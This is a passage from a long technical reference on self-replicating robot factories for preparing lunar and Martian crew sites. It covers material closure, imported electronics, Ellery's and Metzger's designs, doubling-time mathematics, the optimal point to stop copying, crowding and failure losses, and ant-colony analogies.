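Incomplete closure also limits the saving. If c is the closure by mass, Earth must supply a fraction 1 − c of every tonne added, so each tonne launched yields at most 1/(1 − c) tonnes on site, however long the population grows. This limit is 10 tonnes at 90 per cent closure and 25 at 96 per cent.

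Preparing a site for a crew may need much less growth. Ellery and Muscatello's 10-tonne seed would double three times on Mars and add 70 tonnes. At 90 per cent closure, it would need 7 tonnes of imported parts, which the literature calls "vitamins". The mass launched from Earth would then be 17 tonnes instead of 10, for the same 80 tonnes of machinery on Mars. Planners could pack all the imported parts with the seed, so the robots would never have to wait 26 months for a delivery.

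*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) presents a concept design with the same trade-off. The probe weighs under 100 kilograms, prints its mechanical parts from metal, and carries spare sets of electronics from Earth. Each new probe it builds needs one of these sets, so it can build only as many probes as it has spare sets.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

The parts that a system cannot make are usually light, so closure by mass can overstate how independent the system is. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) lists a first set of lunar machines that weighs about 7.7 tonnes, of which electronics make up, by its figures, roughly 390 kilograms, or 5 per cent. A factory that made everything else would have 95 per cent closure by mass, yet it could not produce a working excavator, printer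 or robot without imported electronics.

Chips are the hardest part to make. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery says that a modern chip factory costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 complex physical and chemical processes, which also consume a large stock of reagents. Bearings contain no exotic material, but their balls have to be round to about a micrometre. Precision tools generally take other precision tools to make, and the machine that grinds the balls needs good bearings of its own.

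Adding a chip plant to the seed lets the system make its own chips, but the system must then make the plant's pumps, lenses, valves and furnaces, and the tools for making them. The plant also takes up mass and power that could have gone into copying everything else.

The system also needs chemicals that never end up in a product, such as the hydrogen chloride used to make wire insulation. Most wire insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil, but carbon is scarce in lunar soil, so Ellery would use silicone, which needs less carbon. His process starts by reacting methane from the soil with steam at 850 °C to give carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which combine into methanol. Hydrogen chloride turns the methanol into chloromethane, which reacts with silicon over a copper catalyst. Water then converts the result into silicone and releases the hydrogen chloride for reuse.

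Coating a wire this way takes five reactions, one of them at 50 to 100 times Earth's atmospheric pressure. The catalyst is copper, which is not on Ellery's later list of lunar materials. Chlorine is so scarce on the Moon that he would bring it from Earth, a dependence he also values as a safeguard. In principle the process recovers all the chlorine, but shipments from Earth would have to replace any that leaks or stays in the product.

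### Full closure from the first copy

The 1980 NASA team aimed for full closure of material, parts and energy. Its 100-tonne seed included a chip plant of about 7 tonnes, and the factory would have copied that plant along with everything else. The team was less strict about information closure because its design allowed people on Earth to control the factory.

Later writers describe the plan differently. Metzger and colleagues write that it did not attempt full closure. Ellery (2018), in *The Machine to End All Machines*, says that it called for importing motors and electronics. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, says that it assumed 90 to 96 per cent closure. That range appears in the 1980 report, but it comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to replicate.

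Seven tonnes was a more plausible mass for a chip plant in 1980, when chips were far cruder, than it would be for a plant making today's chips. Even so, whether a plant of that mass is worth including depends on how many times the seed doubles. For a seed that doubles ten times, 7 extra tonnes is little compared with thousands of tonnes of imports. For Ellery and Muscatello's three doublings, the plant would weigh as much as all the imported parts it was supposed to replace.

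### Starting with crude machines

Metzger and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center propose starting with machines that cannot replicate. These would build cruder machines than themselves from poor lunar alloys, and those would build slightly better ones. The group compares this to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and reaching present-day technology in a few decades, with Earth supplying the knowledge and the parts that are hardest to make.

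The group divides the work into generations, each both a level of technology and a round of building. Generation 2.5 adds to the machines of 2.0 without replacing them, so the group counts six generations in all.

| Generation | What it can make | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines |
| 2.0 | The same, in larger amounts | Electronics boxes |
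| 2.5 | Plastics, rubbers, some chemicals, crude electronic components | Electronics boxes |
| 3.0 | More chemicals, simple fabrics, circuit boards | Chips, about 10% of the electronics |
| 4.0 | Advanced materials, chip-making machines | About 5% |
| 5.0 | Chips, complete robots | About 1% |
| 6.0 | Everything it needs | None |

Second-generation machines weigh 2.5 times as much as the Earth-built machines they copy, because weak alloys need thicker parts. Humanoid robots do the assembly. At first they arrive whole from Earth. From the third generation, their frames are made on the Moon, while their cameras, computers, motors and sensors still come from Earth. Information closure also rises. People on Earth steer the first robots despite a delay of about 2.5 seconds, but by the sixth generation the machines run almost by themselves.

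Full closure matters in this plan because the group wants the industry to keep growing and spread to the asteroids. In the group's model, the mass launched from Earth rises exponentially if the industry doesn't make chips locally.

The baseline case needs a total of 41 tonnes from Earth and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots on the Moon. In the reduced case, the machines work at half the average rate, and the total mass stays near 100 tonnes until the system can make its own chips. This case needs only 12 tonnes from Earth and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Holding back growth until closure is complete avoids most of the imports but adds about eight years.

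The model is a spreadsheet, and the group calls its assessment "very rough". Several assumptions matter a great deal:

- Each 3D printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour. Commercial machines managed 0.10 to 0.15 when the group wrote, though it expected casting to make up the difference.
- The site is near a pole, where the Sun can power the machines 70 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, typical of sites nearer the equator, growth falls more than tenfold.
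- The robots assemble machines at a certain speed. If they take three times as long, Earth has to send more of them and the total launched rises to 83 tonnes, unless the schedule stretches by six to eight years.
- Robots become able to learn from trial and error by about 2030.

The group counts only the cost of reaching low Earth orbit, at $10,000 a kilogram, with four kilograms in orbit for each kilogram that lands on the Moon. Landing 12 tonnes therefore costs about $0.5 billion. The group also leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying people to operate them.

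In his newsletter *Import AI 480*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a newer estimate of $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion for landing 12 to 41 tonnes (Clark, November 2026). He assumes list prices for SpaceX's Starship and includes refuelling in orbit. The calculation is rough, and it too covers only transport. His figure for 12 tonnes is about three times the group's, but small beside the $30 billion that NASA plans to spend on its Moon base. At the same price per tonne, the 10,230 tonnes of imports in the earlier example would cost about a trillion dollars to land.

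The plan takes about 20 years, but a crew wouldn't have to wait for it to finish. It includes many more excavators than mining requires, so that they can also build landing pads and roads, and the first chemical plants make oxygen and water. A site could therefore be ready while the machines still depended on Earth for every chip. The group would like people to be there during the early generations, although it doesn't consider them essential.

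### Ellery's short list of materials

Ellery sets the strictest standard, which is that the machine must mine, process, fabricate and assemble everything it consists of. He allows reagents from Earth if the machine recycles them, but no imported material may end up in a product. By that standard, a system that puts imported chips into its copies isn't self-replicating, even at 99.9 per cent closure.

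He would reach full closure by making the machine simpler. Each extra material needs its own extraction plant and each extra type of part its own tools, so he keeps the number of materials, parts and processes as low as he can. He would use nearly the same elements as in his plan for Mars, and would get nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium by digging up the buried remains of metal asteroids. The wires would be kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Making rare-earth magnets from lunar soil is unrealistic, so he prefers motors that use only electromagnets.

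Ellery would use vacuum tubes instead of chips. In a vacuum tube, a heated cathode sends electrons across an evacuated space. The tubes can be made from just glass, tungsten, nickel and kovar. The same technology would appear throughout the system, since an electron gun can also melt metal in a 3D printer and a similar device can turn concentrated sunlight into electricity. Tubes can also last a long time, and Ellery cites one in a BBC transmitter that ran for more than 232,000 hours, or about 26 years.

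Tubes take up far more room than transistors, and Ellery has no proven way to make them small. He proposes to save space by replacing general-purpose computers with small neural networks, each built for one job. Memory looks like a harder problem. He would store programs in magnetic cores, tiny rings that hold one bit each. Even if his simpler machine needed only a thousandth of the 1980 factory's 272 billion bits, it would have to make and wire 272 million rings.

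His group has made more progress on the electric motor than on any other component. He claims that a system able to print motors and electronics could print almost anything, because he regards rovers, drills, pumps and printers as arrangements of motors. By 2018 the group had printed a rotor core and made flat coils by etching copper. A printed electromagnet for the stator, the fixed part of the motor, produced too weak a field to turn the rotor, even with 900 turns of wire.

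Ellery's group then made every part of a working motor by methods it counts as 3D printing, as described in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025). The frame, shaft and bearings were plastic, and the magnetic cores were plastic filled with iron powder. A machine cut the coils from copper foil, and people wound them and assembled the motor by hand. The motor reached about 700 revolutions a minute with very little torque, and the group judged it "too inferior for practical utility".

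The coils were the main cause, since the foil allowed only 17 turns around each pole. In a separate test, the group made a motor with printed magnets and ordinary copper wire on printed cores. It ran at roughly half the speed of the commercial motor it was modeled on.

The experiment shows that printing can produce a motor's parts, but it provides little evidence about material closure. The plastic and copper were bought, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory printed the magnets from neodymium, one of the rare earths that Ellery rules out for the Moon. The motor also lacks printed sensors and control electronics.

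Ellery told Live Science (*Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*) that electronics would probably take much longer than the motor. His group has built an analogue circuit of two artificial neurons that steered a small robot around obstacles on a desktop, but as of 2018 the group had not printed a vacuum tube. *Multi-Material 3D Printing of a Magnetron* (Valsalan, Walls Perez and Ellery, 2024) describes later work on a vacuum tube that generates microwaves.

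*New LAM3D Process Reduces Production Time for Radar, Electronic Warfare Amplifiers* (2025) reports that the American startup Elve cut the time to make a travelling-wave tube, a type of amplifier, from over a year to several weeks by building it in layers. A lunar system would also have to make the materials and equipment, which Elve can buy.

The components Ellery's group has developed don't yet support the description of self-replication as a near-term capability in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025). The group's motor would need better coils, lunar materials, controls and a machine to assemble it before it could drive the printer that makes the next motor.

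### A metallurgist's objections

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a background in industrial process engineering, thinks most discussions of self-replication skip the hardest step, turning rock into parts. He raised four objections in July 2026, but he was writing about interstellar probes that copy themselves using material from asteroids, so some of the objections apply less to the Moon and Mars.

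The first problem is concentrating the ore. Processing plants on Earth separate useful minerals by letting them settle or float in water, which cannot work on an asteroid because gravity is weak and there is no liquid water. Magnets or electric charge might separate the minerals instead, but Marinko notes that nobody has shown this at industrial scale in microgravity, and that fine, charged dust makes both methods work poorly. The Moon and Mars have enough gravity for minerals to settle, though the Moon has the same kind of dust.

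It may be better to leave the soil unsorted. In one process, soil sits in a bath of molten salt while an electric current draws out its oxygen and leaves metal behind. Earlier experiments removed up to 96 per cent of the oxygen from simulated soil of the Moon's dark plains, without melting it. *Characterization of metal products from the molten salt electrolysis* (Schild, Lomax and colleagues, 2025) reports the first quantitative analysis of the metal, using simulated highland soil. Unsorted soil yields mixed metals, which would be better suited to the thick, crude parts in Metzger and colleagues' second generation than to bearings.

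Purer metal requires more chemical processing. Ortega et al., in *Extraction of Aluminum from Lunar Regolith Through Molten Salt Electrolysis*, produced lumps of metal that were more than 85 per cent aluminium from anorthite, a common highland mineral. Their process needs a steady supply of hydrogen chloride, so it depends on scarce chlorine, as Ellery's silicone does. Walls, Ellery and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Demonstration of the Electrochemical Reduction of a Lunar Highland Simulant*, also produced metallic aluminium from simulated highland soil.

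Marinko's second objection is that a furnace needs a lining that survives the heat, and making the lining requires another furnace. One of his readers reported that a chemist who had worked on the problem considered it difficult but solvable in a decade or two. Some reactors for lunar soil avoid the problem by heating only the middle of the load, so that the unmelted soil at the edge protects the walls.

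Lunar Resources (2025), a Houston company, says its reactor extracted oxygen from simulated soil at Kennedy Space Center in December 2024, at what it calls commercial scale. NASA had planned for the project to demonstrate the extraction of metals as well as oxygen. NASA's *MAGMA* project, led by the Colorado School of Mines, aims to take the next step by siphoning molten metal from such a reactor, refining the aluminium and casting it into wire for 3D printers.

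The third objection is that the last few per cent contain the items that are hardest to make, including chips, bearings, sensors and wire insulation. Several readers answered that carbon for plastics is common in space. Some asteroids contain a few per cent of organic matter, and a system could make methane from carbon and water and continue with ordinary chemistry. Mars has carbon dioxide in its air, and Metzger and colleagues would use carbon compounds in the Moon's polar ice. These sources would supply the carbon, but turning it into plastics still takes a long series of reactions. One reader who thought the obstacles could be overcome still called chips by far the biggest.

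His last objection is that a probe would have to work after ageing for tens of thousands of years in space. Such long ageing hardly matters for a site that robots prepare within a few decades, though their machines would still have to make spare parts faster than the old parts wore out.

Marinko asked whether anyone had drawn a full flowsheet for one simple loop, from asteroid rock to finished iron parts, using nothing from Earth. A flowsheet records every input, output and loss in a process, so it would show how much chlorine leaks away or how often a lining needs replacing. One reader thought drawing one would not be difficult but didn't supply one. Without flowsheets, a figure such as 96 per cent closure is a guess about which parts a system could make, and it leaves out what the system would use up in making them.

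### Robots that build robots on Earth

Factories on Earth have used robots to make robots for decades, including Fanuc's plant near Lake Yamanaka. Makers of humanoid robots now plan to do the same. In February 2025, Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced that Apptronik's Apollo robots would work in Jabil's factories and might eventually help build more Apollos. In March 2025, Figure announced a plant designed to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, with some of its own robots working on the line.

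These plans cover only the end of the supply chain, where robots carry and assemble components. Other firms supply the rest, as they do at Fanuc's plant. Even if robots did all the assembly, a plant that made only robots would reach at most the first of the 1980 team's four stages.

The experiments with lunar soil cover the other end of the chain, from soil to raw metal. Ellery's motor covers a short stretch in the middle, from bought feedstock to one component. The largest gap is between raw metal and finished parts. On Earth, thousands of specialised firms turn one into the other, and many make tools for the others.

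## How fast the population can grow before the crew arrives

A self-replicating seed would be little use to a crew if it grew too slowly, even if it could make all its own parts. It spends its first years making more machines, while ordinary robots can start preparing the site soon after they land. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long the planners can wait and on the doubling time, the time the system needs to double its productive capacity.

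### Adding and doubling

A factory that doesn't copy itself makes the same amount every year. Freitas and Merkle describe how a NASA working group compared such a factory with a self-replicating one in 1979. Each starts with 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon and has to make a million tonnes of solar cells, enough for power satellites that generate 500 gigawatts. The ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, while the self-replicating one would need less than 20.

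The ordinary factory produces 167 tonnes a year, somewhat more than its own mass. A self-replicating factory that started with the same output could finish the job within 20 years if it doubled about every year and a half. This job suits replication unusually well because the product weighs 10,000 times as much as the seed. Preparing a site for a crew is a far smaller job, so replication has less chance to be worthwhile.

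NASA's 1980 team assumed that its lunar factory would copy itself in a year, after a first year of unpacking. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore give the number of working years needed to reach N factories as

T = 1 + log₂ N

Ten years of copying produces 1,024 factories, or one factory that has grown a thousandfold, with a power supply of about 2 gigawatts. This projection assumes continuous power. According to *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, an appendix to the study, each working year would take two calendar years if the factory stored no energy for the night. Thousandfold growth would then take 22 years, including the time to unpack.

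The team also considered a faster scheme, in which all the existing factories work together on one new factory at a time. Each copy then enters service sooner and can help build the next. The team's table lists 33,617 factories after the same ten years of copying, but this is too high because the formula used six months for a lone factory to build its first copy, instead of the year the team assumed. The corrected figure is about 12,400.

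Freitas and Merkle calculate the upper limit on population growth. If every component starts work the moment it is complete, the population after n copying periods is eⁿ, or about 22,000 after ten. A factory that can make its own mass in a year would then double in a little over eight months. Estimates of "replication time" and "doubling time" can therefore differ for the same machine.

### Counting each generation

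If each machine makes r copies per generation and then carries on copying, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)ⁱ

In Ellery's lunar example, each machine produces two offspring per generation for 13 generations, which gives 3¹³, or about 1.59 million machines. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) instead adds up (1 + r)ⁱ for all 13 generations, where r is the number of offspring per generation. The sum is about 2.4 million, which the paper gives as roughly 2 million.

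Adding together the populations of successive generations counts surviving parents repeatedly. If one machine makes two copies, the first generation ends with three machines. Each of the three then makes two more, so the second generation ends with nine, three old and six new. Adding three and nine gives twelve, which counts the three older machines twice. By the thirteenth generation, the sum has counted those three machines 13 times.

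If each machine stopped after making two copies of itself, there would be seven machines after two generations instead of nine. After 13 generations there would be 16,383, about a hundredth of Ellery's 1.59 million.

Having more offspring per generation doesn't necessarily make a population grow faster. A machine that works at a constant speed takes twice as long to make two copies as to make one. In the time needed for 13 generations of two offspring each, a population making one copy per machine per generation would double 26 times, growing from one machine to 67 million. Freitas and Merkle conclude that making one copy at a time is fastest unless extra copies are quicker to make than the first.

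Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's plans for a field of lunar factories show the same effect. In both layouts that Freitas and Gilbreath reproduce, every factory stops after three copies. If each factory builds its three copies simultaneously, the field has 40 factories after nine copying periods. If each builds them one after another, the field reaches 326, because the first copy can start reproducing while its parent is still building the second. Without the limit of three copies, it would reach 512.

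Darbro and von Tiesenhausen (1983), in *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems*, compare options for factories that make two copies each. After six periods, there are 127 factories if each builds its copies simultaneously and 33 if it builds them one after the other. However, the comparison assumes that a factory can build two copies in the time it would take to build one. They consider simultaneous building impractical, partly because of the large flows of material. If two copies took twice as long, it would reach only 15 factories. A third option also ends at 15, because it stops each line after three generations to limit defects.

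### When to stop copying

A population that copied itself right up to the deadline would have enormous capacity and no landing pad. The best time to stop follows from a short calculation, which is this reference's own. It calls the seed, or any complete copy of it, a unit. It assumes that:

- capacity doubles steadily every d years, starting from one unit;
- units make nothing else while they are copying;
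- they all switch to site work at once, without delay;
- nothing breaks down, and any number of units can share the work efficiently.

Suppose that the deadline is T years away and copying stops after s years. The population is then 2^(s/d), and it has T − s years left to build. The work it completes, in unit-years, is

W = 2^(s/d) × (T − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

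T − s = d / ln 2 ≈ 1.44d

The robots should therefore stop copying themselves 1.44 doubling times before the deadline, however distant the deadline is. Until then, a day of copying adds robots that will do more work by the deadline than the existing robots could have done that day, but robots added later have too little time left to make up for the lost work.

With a one-year doubling time and a ten-year deadline, a population grown from one seed gets the most work done if it stops copying at year 8.56, when it has about 377 units. These units then complete about 543 unit-years of work, compared with 10 if the seed never copied itself. Stopping at year 5 would yield 160. If the units reproduce in whole yearly rounds, the best time to stop is year 8 or 9, both of which yield 512.

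The robots complete much more site work if they multiply first and build later than if they do both throughout. If they always spent half their effort on copying themselves and half on the site, they would complete only 45 unit-years of site work in the same ten years. Some site work has to come early, though, because the robots may need roads and power before they can expand.

Hall reached an equivalent result for molecular machines in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*. He fixed the size of the job and looked for the fastest way to finish it. His rule is that the machines should switch from copying themselves to building when their combined size reaches 69 per cent of the job's size, since ln 2 is about 0.69. The remaining work then takes 1.44 generations. In his example, a single simple machine would need more than 600 years to build a much more complicated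 one. If it first copied itself for 17 generations, the resulting 131,072 machines could finish the job about three weeks after the start.

*On the Exponential Growth of Geometric Shapes* (2023) proposes the same order for modular robots on other planets. A few modules would copy themselves until there was one for each robot the mission needed. The modules would then grow in parallel, each into a complete robot.

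Hall's rule assumes that the self-replicating machines can also do the final job. In a factory design, the factory robots must first build the worker robots that prepare the site. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) extends Hall's analysis to systems that make copies, tools and products at different rates.

A simple version shows how much this matters. If the factory stops copying itself after s years and then turns out workers at a steady rate, the number of workers rises in proportion to the time since the switch. Their total work is proportional to

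2^(s/d) × (T − s)²

The workers' total output is greatest if the factory stops copying itself 2d/ln 2, or about 2.89 doubling times, before the deadline, where d is the doubling time. In the ten-year example, this is just after year 7. Copying then multiplies their output by about 11.5, compared with 54 when the copying machines can do the site work themselves.

### What fits between launches to Mars

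If a seed with a one-year doubling time had 26 months to work on Mars, it would do best to copy itself for about nine months and build for the remaining 17. It would complete 2.38 unit-years of building, 10 per cent more than the 2.17 it would complete without copying. If set-up took a year, copying would bring no gain, because only 14 months would remain and copying should stop 17 months before the deadline. A seed that had to build separate workers shouldn't copy itself at all in 26 months, even with no set-up.

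A realistic schedule leaves even less time for growth, because the seed spends about six months in flight and a finished site should run unattended for 26 months before the crew leaves Earth. The table allows for both, plus a year of set-up, and compares the seed with ordinary robots that weigh the same, do the same work per tonne and start as soon as they land.

| Months from first launch to crew's departure | Self-replicating seed (unit-years) | One load of ordinary robots (unit-years) | A load at every launch opportunity (unit-years) |
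|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 78 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 104 | 17 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 130 | 76 | 8.2 | 20 |

The seed overtakes repeated deliveries only if the crew waits at least 104 months, or nearly nine years. By then the ordinary robots have needed three landings instead of one, so the seed may save money somewhat sooner. If the doubling time were two years, the seed wouldn't overtake repeated deliveries unless the crew left at least 182 months, or about 15 years, after the first launch.

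The comparison favours the seed, because a tonne of ordinary robots contains no furnaces or machine tools and could probably do more site work than a tonne of seed. The schedule also leaves out development. *Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980) sets out a 20-year programme just to develop and demonstrate the technology.

The wait matters less on the Moon, because planners could send the crew at almost any time once the site was ready. They could also let the seed grow for longer without missing a launch opportunity.

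### How short the doubling time could be

Other estimates are shorter than the 1980 team's one year. The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-tonne lunar installation that could copy its main equipment in 90 days. Its chemical plant would produce 23 tonnes of aluminium, iron and silicon in that time. At that rate, producing the installation's full mass would take nearly five months, even with no waste. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a doubling time of months plausible for robots on Earth, where they could draw on existing industry.

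*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) gives figures for individual machines. A machine that makes steel pipe can produce its own mass in two days, while machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. Shubov estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole path from raw metal to finished product, which might involve five machines and then assembly robots. The estimate leaves out mining, smelting and the power plant, so it is not a doubling time for the factory. People would also direct Shubov's factory, and it would import its most complicated machinery.

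The power supply limits growth to a much slower pace. The 1980 factory would use 1.7 megawatts for a year to make 100 tonnes of machinery, or about 540 megajoules per kilogram. Extracting aluminium by basic electrolysis takes only 80 megajoules per kilogram, by Shubov's figures. To copy itself in 20 days with the same energy, the factory would need 31 megawatts. Its solar canopy weighs 22 tonnes, so one supplying 31 megawatts would weigh about 400 tonnes, four times as much as the entire seed. Even a factory made only of solar canopy would take about 80 days to collect the energy needed to make another.

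Darkness lengthens the doubling time and interrupts building. If a lunar factory stops every night, ten calendar years contain five working years, and the best output falls from 543 unit-years to 17. Near a pole, with sunlight 70 per cent of the time, the best output would be 68 unit-years. These figures leave out set-up. Stored energy would help, but the seed would have to carry the storage equipment and copy it along with everything else.

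Ore quality affects how much the robots must dig. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate that the lunar factory needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to get enough of every element, assuming they all come from the same soil. A 100-tonne copy would therefore take 4,500 tonnes of soil. The hardest element to obtain determines the total, so halving its concentration would double the digging.

Processing that much soil could be harder than digging it. The satellite programme review gives a lunar chemical plant's capacity as at least 40 times its own mass each year. At that minimum rate, processing 4,500 tonnes a year would require a plant of about 110 tonnes, more than the mass of the whole seed. The one-year doubling time therefore depends on a considerably faster chemical process or a design that needs less soil.

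### Why growth slows as the site fills up

Even if the first few doublings go to plan, later ones may take longer. A factory surrounded by others has nowhere to put another copy. Freitas and Merkle give an example by Taneja and Walsh, in which identical square factories fill a flat surface. Growth is exponential for four generations, after which only the factories near the edge have room to reproduce. The population then follows

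P = 2n² − 6n + 8

where n is the number of generations. After ten generations there are 148 factories instead of 1,024. With yearly generations and a ten-year deadline, copying should now stop after seven years, when there are 64 factories. They would complete 192 unit-years of work, compared with 512 if space were unlimited.

Freitas and Merkle point out that starting at several well-separated sites postpones the crowding. The 1980 team also suggested leaving corridors through the factory so that its interior could keep growing. Ellery and Muscatello's Mars mission would complete its three doublings before crowding began.

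Haulage also becomes harder as the population grows. If the round lunar factory grew a thousandfold in area, its radius would increase from 60 metres to about 1.9 kilometres. It would need a thousand times as much soil, but its edge would be only about 32 times longer, so each metre of edge would have to admit about 32 times as much. Doubling from 512 to 1,024 times the original size would take about 2.3 million tonnes of soil in a year. More mining robots could carry the extra load, but they would have to travel further and share the same entrances. Ellery and Eiben expect similar traffic jams around any central depot that supplies a growing population.

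Losses from breakdowns compound as growth does, because each early failure also removes all the copies that the unit would have made. If units in the ten-year example fail permanently at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the doubling time rises from 12 months to 14, and the best output falls by 60 per cent, from 543 unit-years to about 216. The output of a seed that never copied itself would fall by only 37 per cent, from 10 unit-years to 6.3. Repairs can prevent some of these losses, but they take up time and parts that could have gone into new machines.

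A shortage of imported parts can stop growth. If a population on Mars ran out of chips just after a launch opportunity, it would have to wait more than two years for the next delivery. If it had been doubling every year, it would miss more than two doublings.

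## The comparison with ant colonies

The growth calculations assumed that any number of units could share the work efficiently. A real population would have to divide many jobs among many kinds of machine, and people often use an ant colony as the model for how it might do this. The comparison involves four claims: a colony reproduces although most of its members do not, nobody commands it, simple local rules produce large structures, and labour moves to where it is needed.

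In November 2002, Silvano Colombano, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, organised a workshop called Robosphere on "self-sustaining robotic ecologies", groups of robots that survive by exchanging energy, materials and information. According to Freitas and Merkle, the aim was to keep robots on planetary surfaces for long periods or permanently, which would produce more science at lower cost and with less risk of mission failure. The topics included small teams of robots that repair one another, outposts where robots build their own shelters, robotic "highways" and "factories", and colony models from biology. The next year, Colombano proposed such colonies as precursors to human exploration of other planets.

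Mutual repair may be the most useful part of this idea for a crew. Robots that repaired each other might maintain a finished site on Mars for its 26 unattended months without making new robots.

### The queen and the factory

An ant colony is a fair model of factory replication, in which only the whole set of specialised machines can reproduce. A fire ant queen lays the eggs, while her sterile workers dig the nest, gather food and feed the larvae. In a robot population, the factory robots correspond to the queen and the worker robots to her workers.

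The comparison also holds when the members that produce new ones are lost. In many ant species, a colony that loses its only queen cannot replace her, so it dies out once the remaining workers die. A robot population that permanently lost its factory robots would likewise die out once its remaining robots stopped working.

A queen ant does much less than a robot factory. She lays eggs, and each egg contains a complete genetic description and grows into an ant if the workers feed and tend it. Robots do not grow, so the factory has to make and assemble every part.

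Ants and robots also differ in where they keep the description. Every ant carries a full set of genes, and in most species a female larva becomes a queen or a worker largely because of how the workers feed it. A paving robot doesn't need instructions for building other robots. Engineers could keep the description in the factory, so a stray worker robot would have neither the tools nor the information to start a new population.

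An ant colony grows by adding workers and reproduces by raising winged queens and males, which fly off and mate. In many species each new queen then digs a chamber, seals herself in and raises her first workers alone, living on her fat and on the wing muscles she no longer needs. The lunar factory proposed in 1980 would likewise grow at its rim but reproduce only by sending out a new seed.

A founding queen resembles the seed of a robot population because she has to produce her first workers from a small stock of supplies. But most founding queens die before they establish a colony, and the species survives because its colonies send out so many. A space programme could afford only a few seeds, so it could not rely on numbers in the same way.

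A few ant species come closer to unit replication. The clonal raider ant has no queens, and its workers lay eggs that develop without fertilisation. But the workers raise their young together, and a single ant would have little chance of starting a colony.

### A colony without a commander

An ant queen doesn't assign tasks to workers, though in many species her scent discourages them from laying eggs. Workers respond to what they encounter around them. Among desert harvester ants, for example, foragers waiting in the nest are more likely to leave when others return with seeds more often. More ants therefore go out when food is plentiful, although no ant knows how much there is.

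Unlike ant colonies, most designs for robot factories have a central controller, such as the computer in the 1980 design, partly because a factory has to make its parts in matching quantities. A digging robot can detect a heap of soil in its way, but a robot that casts motor housings can't tell from its surroundings that the assembly sector will need 400 of them next month. Local signals could help, as they do in car plants where an empty parts bin prompts the previous station to make more, but they would be slower to correct a shortage that started several steps away.

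The robots that come closest to a reproducing colony also depend on a central planner. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which robots and structures are built from the same blocks. Each block is an open cube about 10 centimetres across and weighs 65 grams. Some blocks carry motors, grippers or a computer, and a robot assembled from them crawls over the structure like an inchworm. It receives one task each time it returns to a pickup station.

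Before construction starts, the central computer decides whether each robot will work on the structure, assemble another robot of the same size, or assemble a larger one. It chooses the combination that would finish soonest with the available stock of ready-made parts. Planners of a self-replicating seed face the same choice between copying and building, but here the computer searches for the answer instead of using the formula.

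Abdel-Rahman and colleagues calculated how much adding robots would speed up the building of a large cube. If a single robot carries one block at a time, doubling the cube's side length makes the job take about 16 times as long, because there are eight times as many blocks and each trip is twice as long. If the number of robots also doubles, the job takes about eight times as long. Adding larger robots that carry ready-assembled groups of blocks reduces this to about four times as long. In simulations of a cone-shaped structure, larger teams always finished sooner, although each robot contributed less.

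The 2022 robots copied themselves only in simulation, because the magnets that joined their blocks were too weak. In 2024 Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld replaced the magnets with solder that the robot's own circuits melt (*Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*). One robot then assembled a second from eight modules, which a person handed to it one at a time. Each joint took about six minutes to melt and cool, so the seven joints needed at least 42 minutes. Towards the end, the first robot could no longer reach high enough, so the unfinished robot moved to let the first attach the last modules. The two robots then built a small beam that held the weight of one of them.

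The second robot did not build a third, so the experiment falls short of the fertility test in the 1980 team's first stage. In repeated walking tests, 7.1 per cent of steps failed, mainly because the robot couldn't detect and correct a bad step. If failures are independent, a robot has about a 23 per cent chance of taking 20 steps without a failure.

The group's next robot was better at construction. Smith, Kyaw and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly*, had two robots build a small bench that could hold two people. Each robot carried plastic blocks of up to 16 cells, so one robot could assemble a 64-cell cube in four placements. A central computer planned every route and sent the movement commands. It also had to have the robots place the two halves of the backrest at the same time, because they would otherwise have collided.

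In simulation, adding robots shortened the work less than proportionally, partly because each robot built its own staircase to reach the structure. The robots are modular so that one robot might eventually assemble others, but the 2025 experiments did not include this.

All these robots rely on people for finished motors, circuit boards and blocks. The review *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* notes that earlier self-reproducing robots had the same dependence. The MIT work shows that a robot can assemble another of its own type, but it has nothing like the lunar factory's chemical and fabrication sectors.

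### Building by changing the ground

A central planner matters less for clearing or piling soil, because a robot can detect much of what needs doing. Insects coordinate such work partly by stigmergy, in which each worker responds to changes that others have made to their surroundings. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild their nests. A termite that finds a small pile of soil pellets is likely to add its own, which makes the pile more attractive to the next termite. Pillars grow this way without any termite following a plan.

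Ant trails follow the same principle. An ant that finds food lays a scent on its way home, and the ants that follow the trail strengthen it. The scent evaporates, so the trail fades when the food runs out.

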